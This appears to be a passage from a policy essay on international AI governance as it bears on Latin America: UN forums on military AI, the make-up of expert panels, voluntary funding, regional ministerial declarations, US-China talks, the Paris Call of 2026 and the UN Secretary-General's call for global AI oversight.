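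The General Assembly handles military AI separately. In December 2024, 159 states voted for a resolution on military AI and its implications for peace and security, after which the Secretary-General collected the views of governments and civil society. By comparison, 63 states endorsed the document from that year's summit on military AI in Seoul. The larger number shows that many governments want to be heard on the subject, though consulting them gives them far less say than letting them draft rules.

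It is also unclear whom the experts on a scientific panel can speak for. Specialists listed under a country in the Global South often trained in the North or work there. Martínez, for example, is an Argentine who works in Barcelona. A list may therefore be balanced by nationality but much less so by experience.

The reply is that people keep what they know when they move. Martínez taught in Buenos Aires before she left. Excluding emigrants would also penalise countries twice, for lacking the laboratories that might have kept their scientists and again for losing them. Place of work is also not a very good way to classify people. Of Martínez's two co-authors, Edson Prestes earned all his degrees in Brazil and teaches there, while Nayat Sánchez-Pi has a doctorate from Madrid and runs the Chilean centre of a French state research institute.

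The reply works better for some questions than for others. Whether a model can help someone write malicious software does not depend on where the tester lives. But people who have watched a welfare ministry in the region use an algorithm may disagree with those who have not about which systems deserve study. A panel could meet much of the criticism by including people with that experience, whatever their nationality.

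### Money and regional cooperation

Funding has been harder to secure than seats. In July 2025, ten months after the Advisory Body proposed its global fund, the Secretary-General set out voluntary options for financing capacity building in report A/79/966. Voluntary funding lets a few willing donors start without waiting for everyone else. But donors can also stop, and a ministry that wants to employ its own AI inspectors needs to know it can still pay them in five years.

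The military commission is a small example of such funding. The Dutch government set it up, and the British foreign office paid for the series of policy notes. According to Prestes and colleagues, the experts were fully free to choose their topics, so the northern funders did not decide what Martínez wrote about. One adviser, Mohammed Soliman, chose to write about the Global South and middle powers. The funding produced useful papers, but it did not give any country a lasting team of specialists.

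Latin American governments have kept meeting about AI since the Santiago Declaration of 2023. Ministers met in Cartagena and Montevideo in 2024 and in Santo Domingo in June 2026, and the process now has a roadmap for 2026–2027.

Thirty Latin American civil society organisations also put forward a position paper in 2026, following consultations run by the regional centre of Globethics (2026), an ethics organisation based in Geneva. They present it as continuing the work of the Santiago Declaration and the Advisory Body's final report. They also invoke UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, a 2024 General Assembly resolution, the OECD's AI principles and the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

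The last two are awkward sources for a regional position. Both are among the seven initiatives in the Advisory Body's count, so the organisations are relying partly on rules that most of the region's governments did not help to write. But they have a good practical reason to do so. The Council of Europe's convention is a treaty, which binds the states that ratify it, whereas the Santiago Declaration is a statement of intent. A campaigner who wants to hold a government to a commitment may find a text with legal force more useful than one written in the region.

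### Rule-making in late 2026

While the UN was setting up its forums, the two countries with the most advanced AI dealt with each other directly. In November 2023 the American and Chinese heads of state agreed to hold talks on AI risks. A year later they agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as GC REAIM recounts. In September 2026 the United States announced a new dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

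The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, as Voice of America reported that month. No Latin American state takes part in the dialogue. Latin Americans would still benefit if it prevented a nuclear accident, and two governments can probably agree on how to do that faster than 193 can. The case for including Latin America is stronger where the two powers agree on standards that other countries will then have to accept.

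Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Neither the United States nor China joined. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. France and Canada were two of the six countries, so at most four of the 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean can have signed.

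Two weeks later, on 23 November, António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). He addressed every UN member, including all the Latin American states, but his call does not oblige any of them to negotiate.
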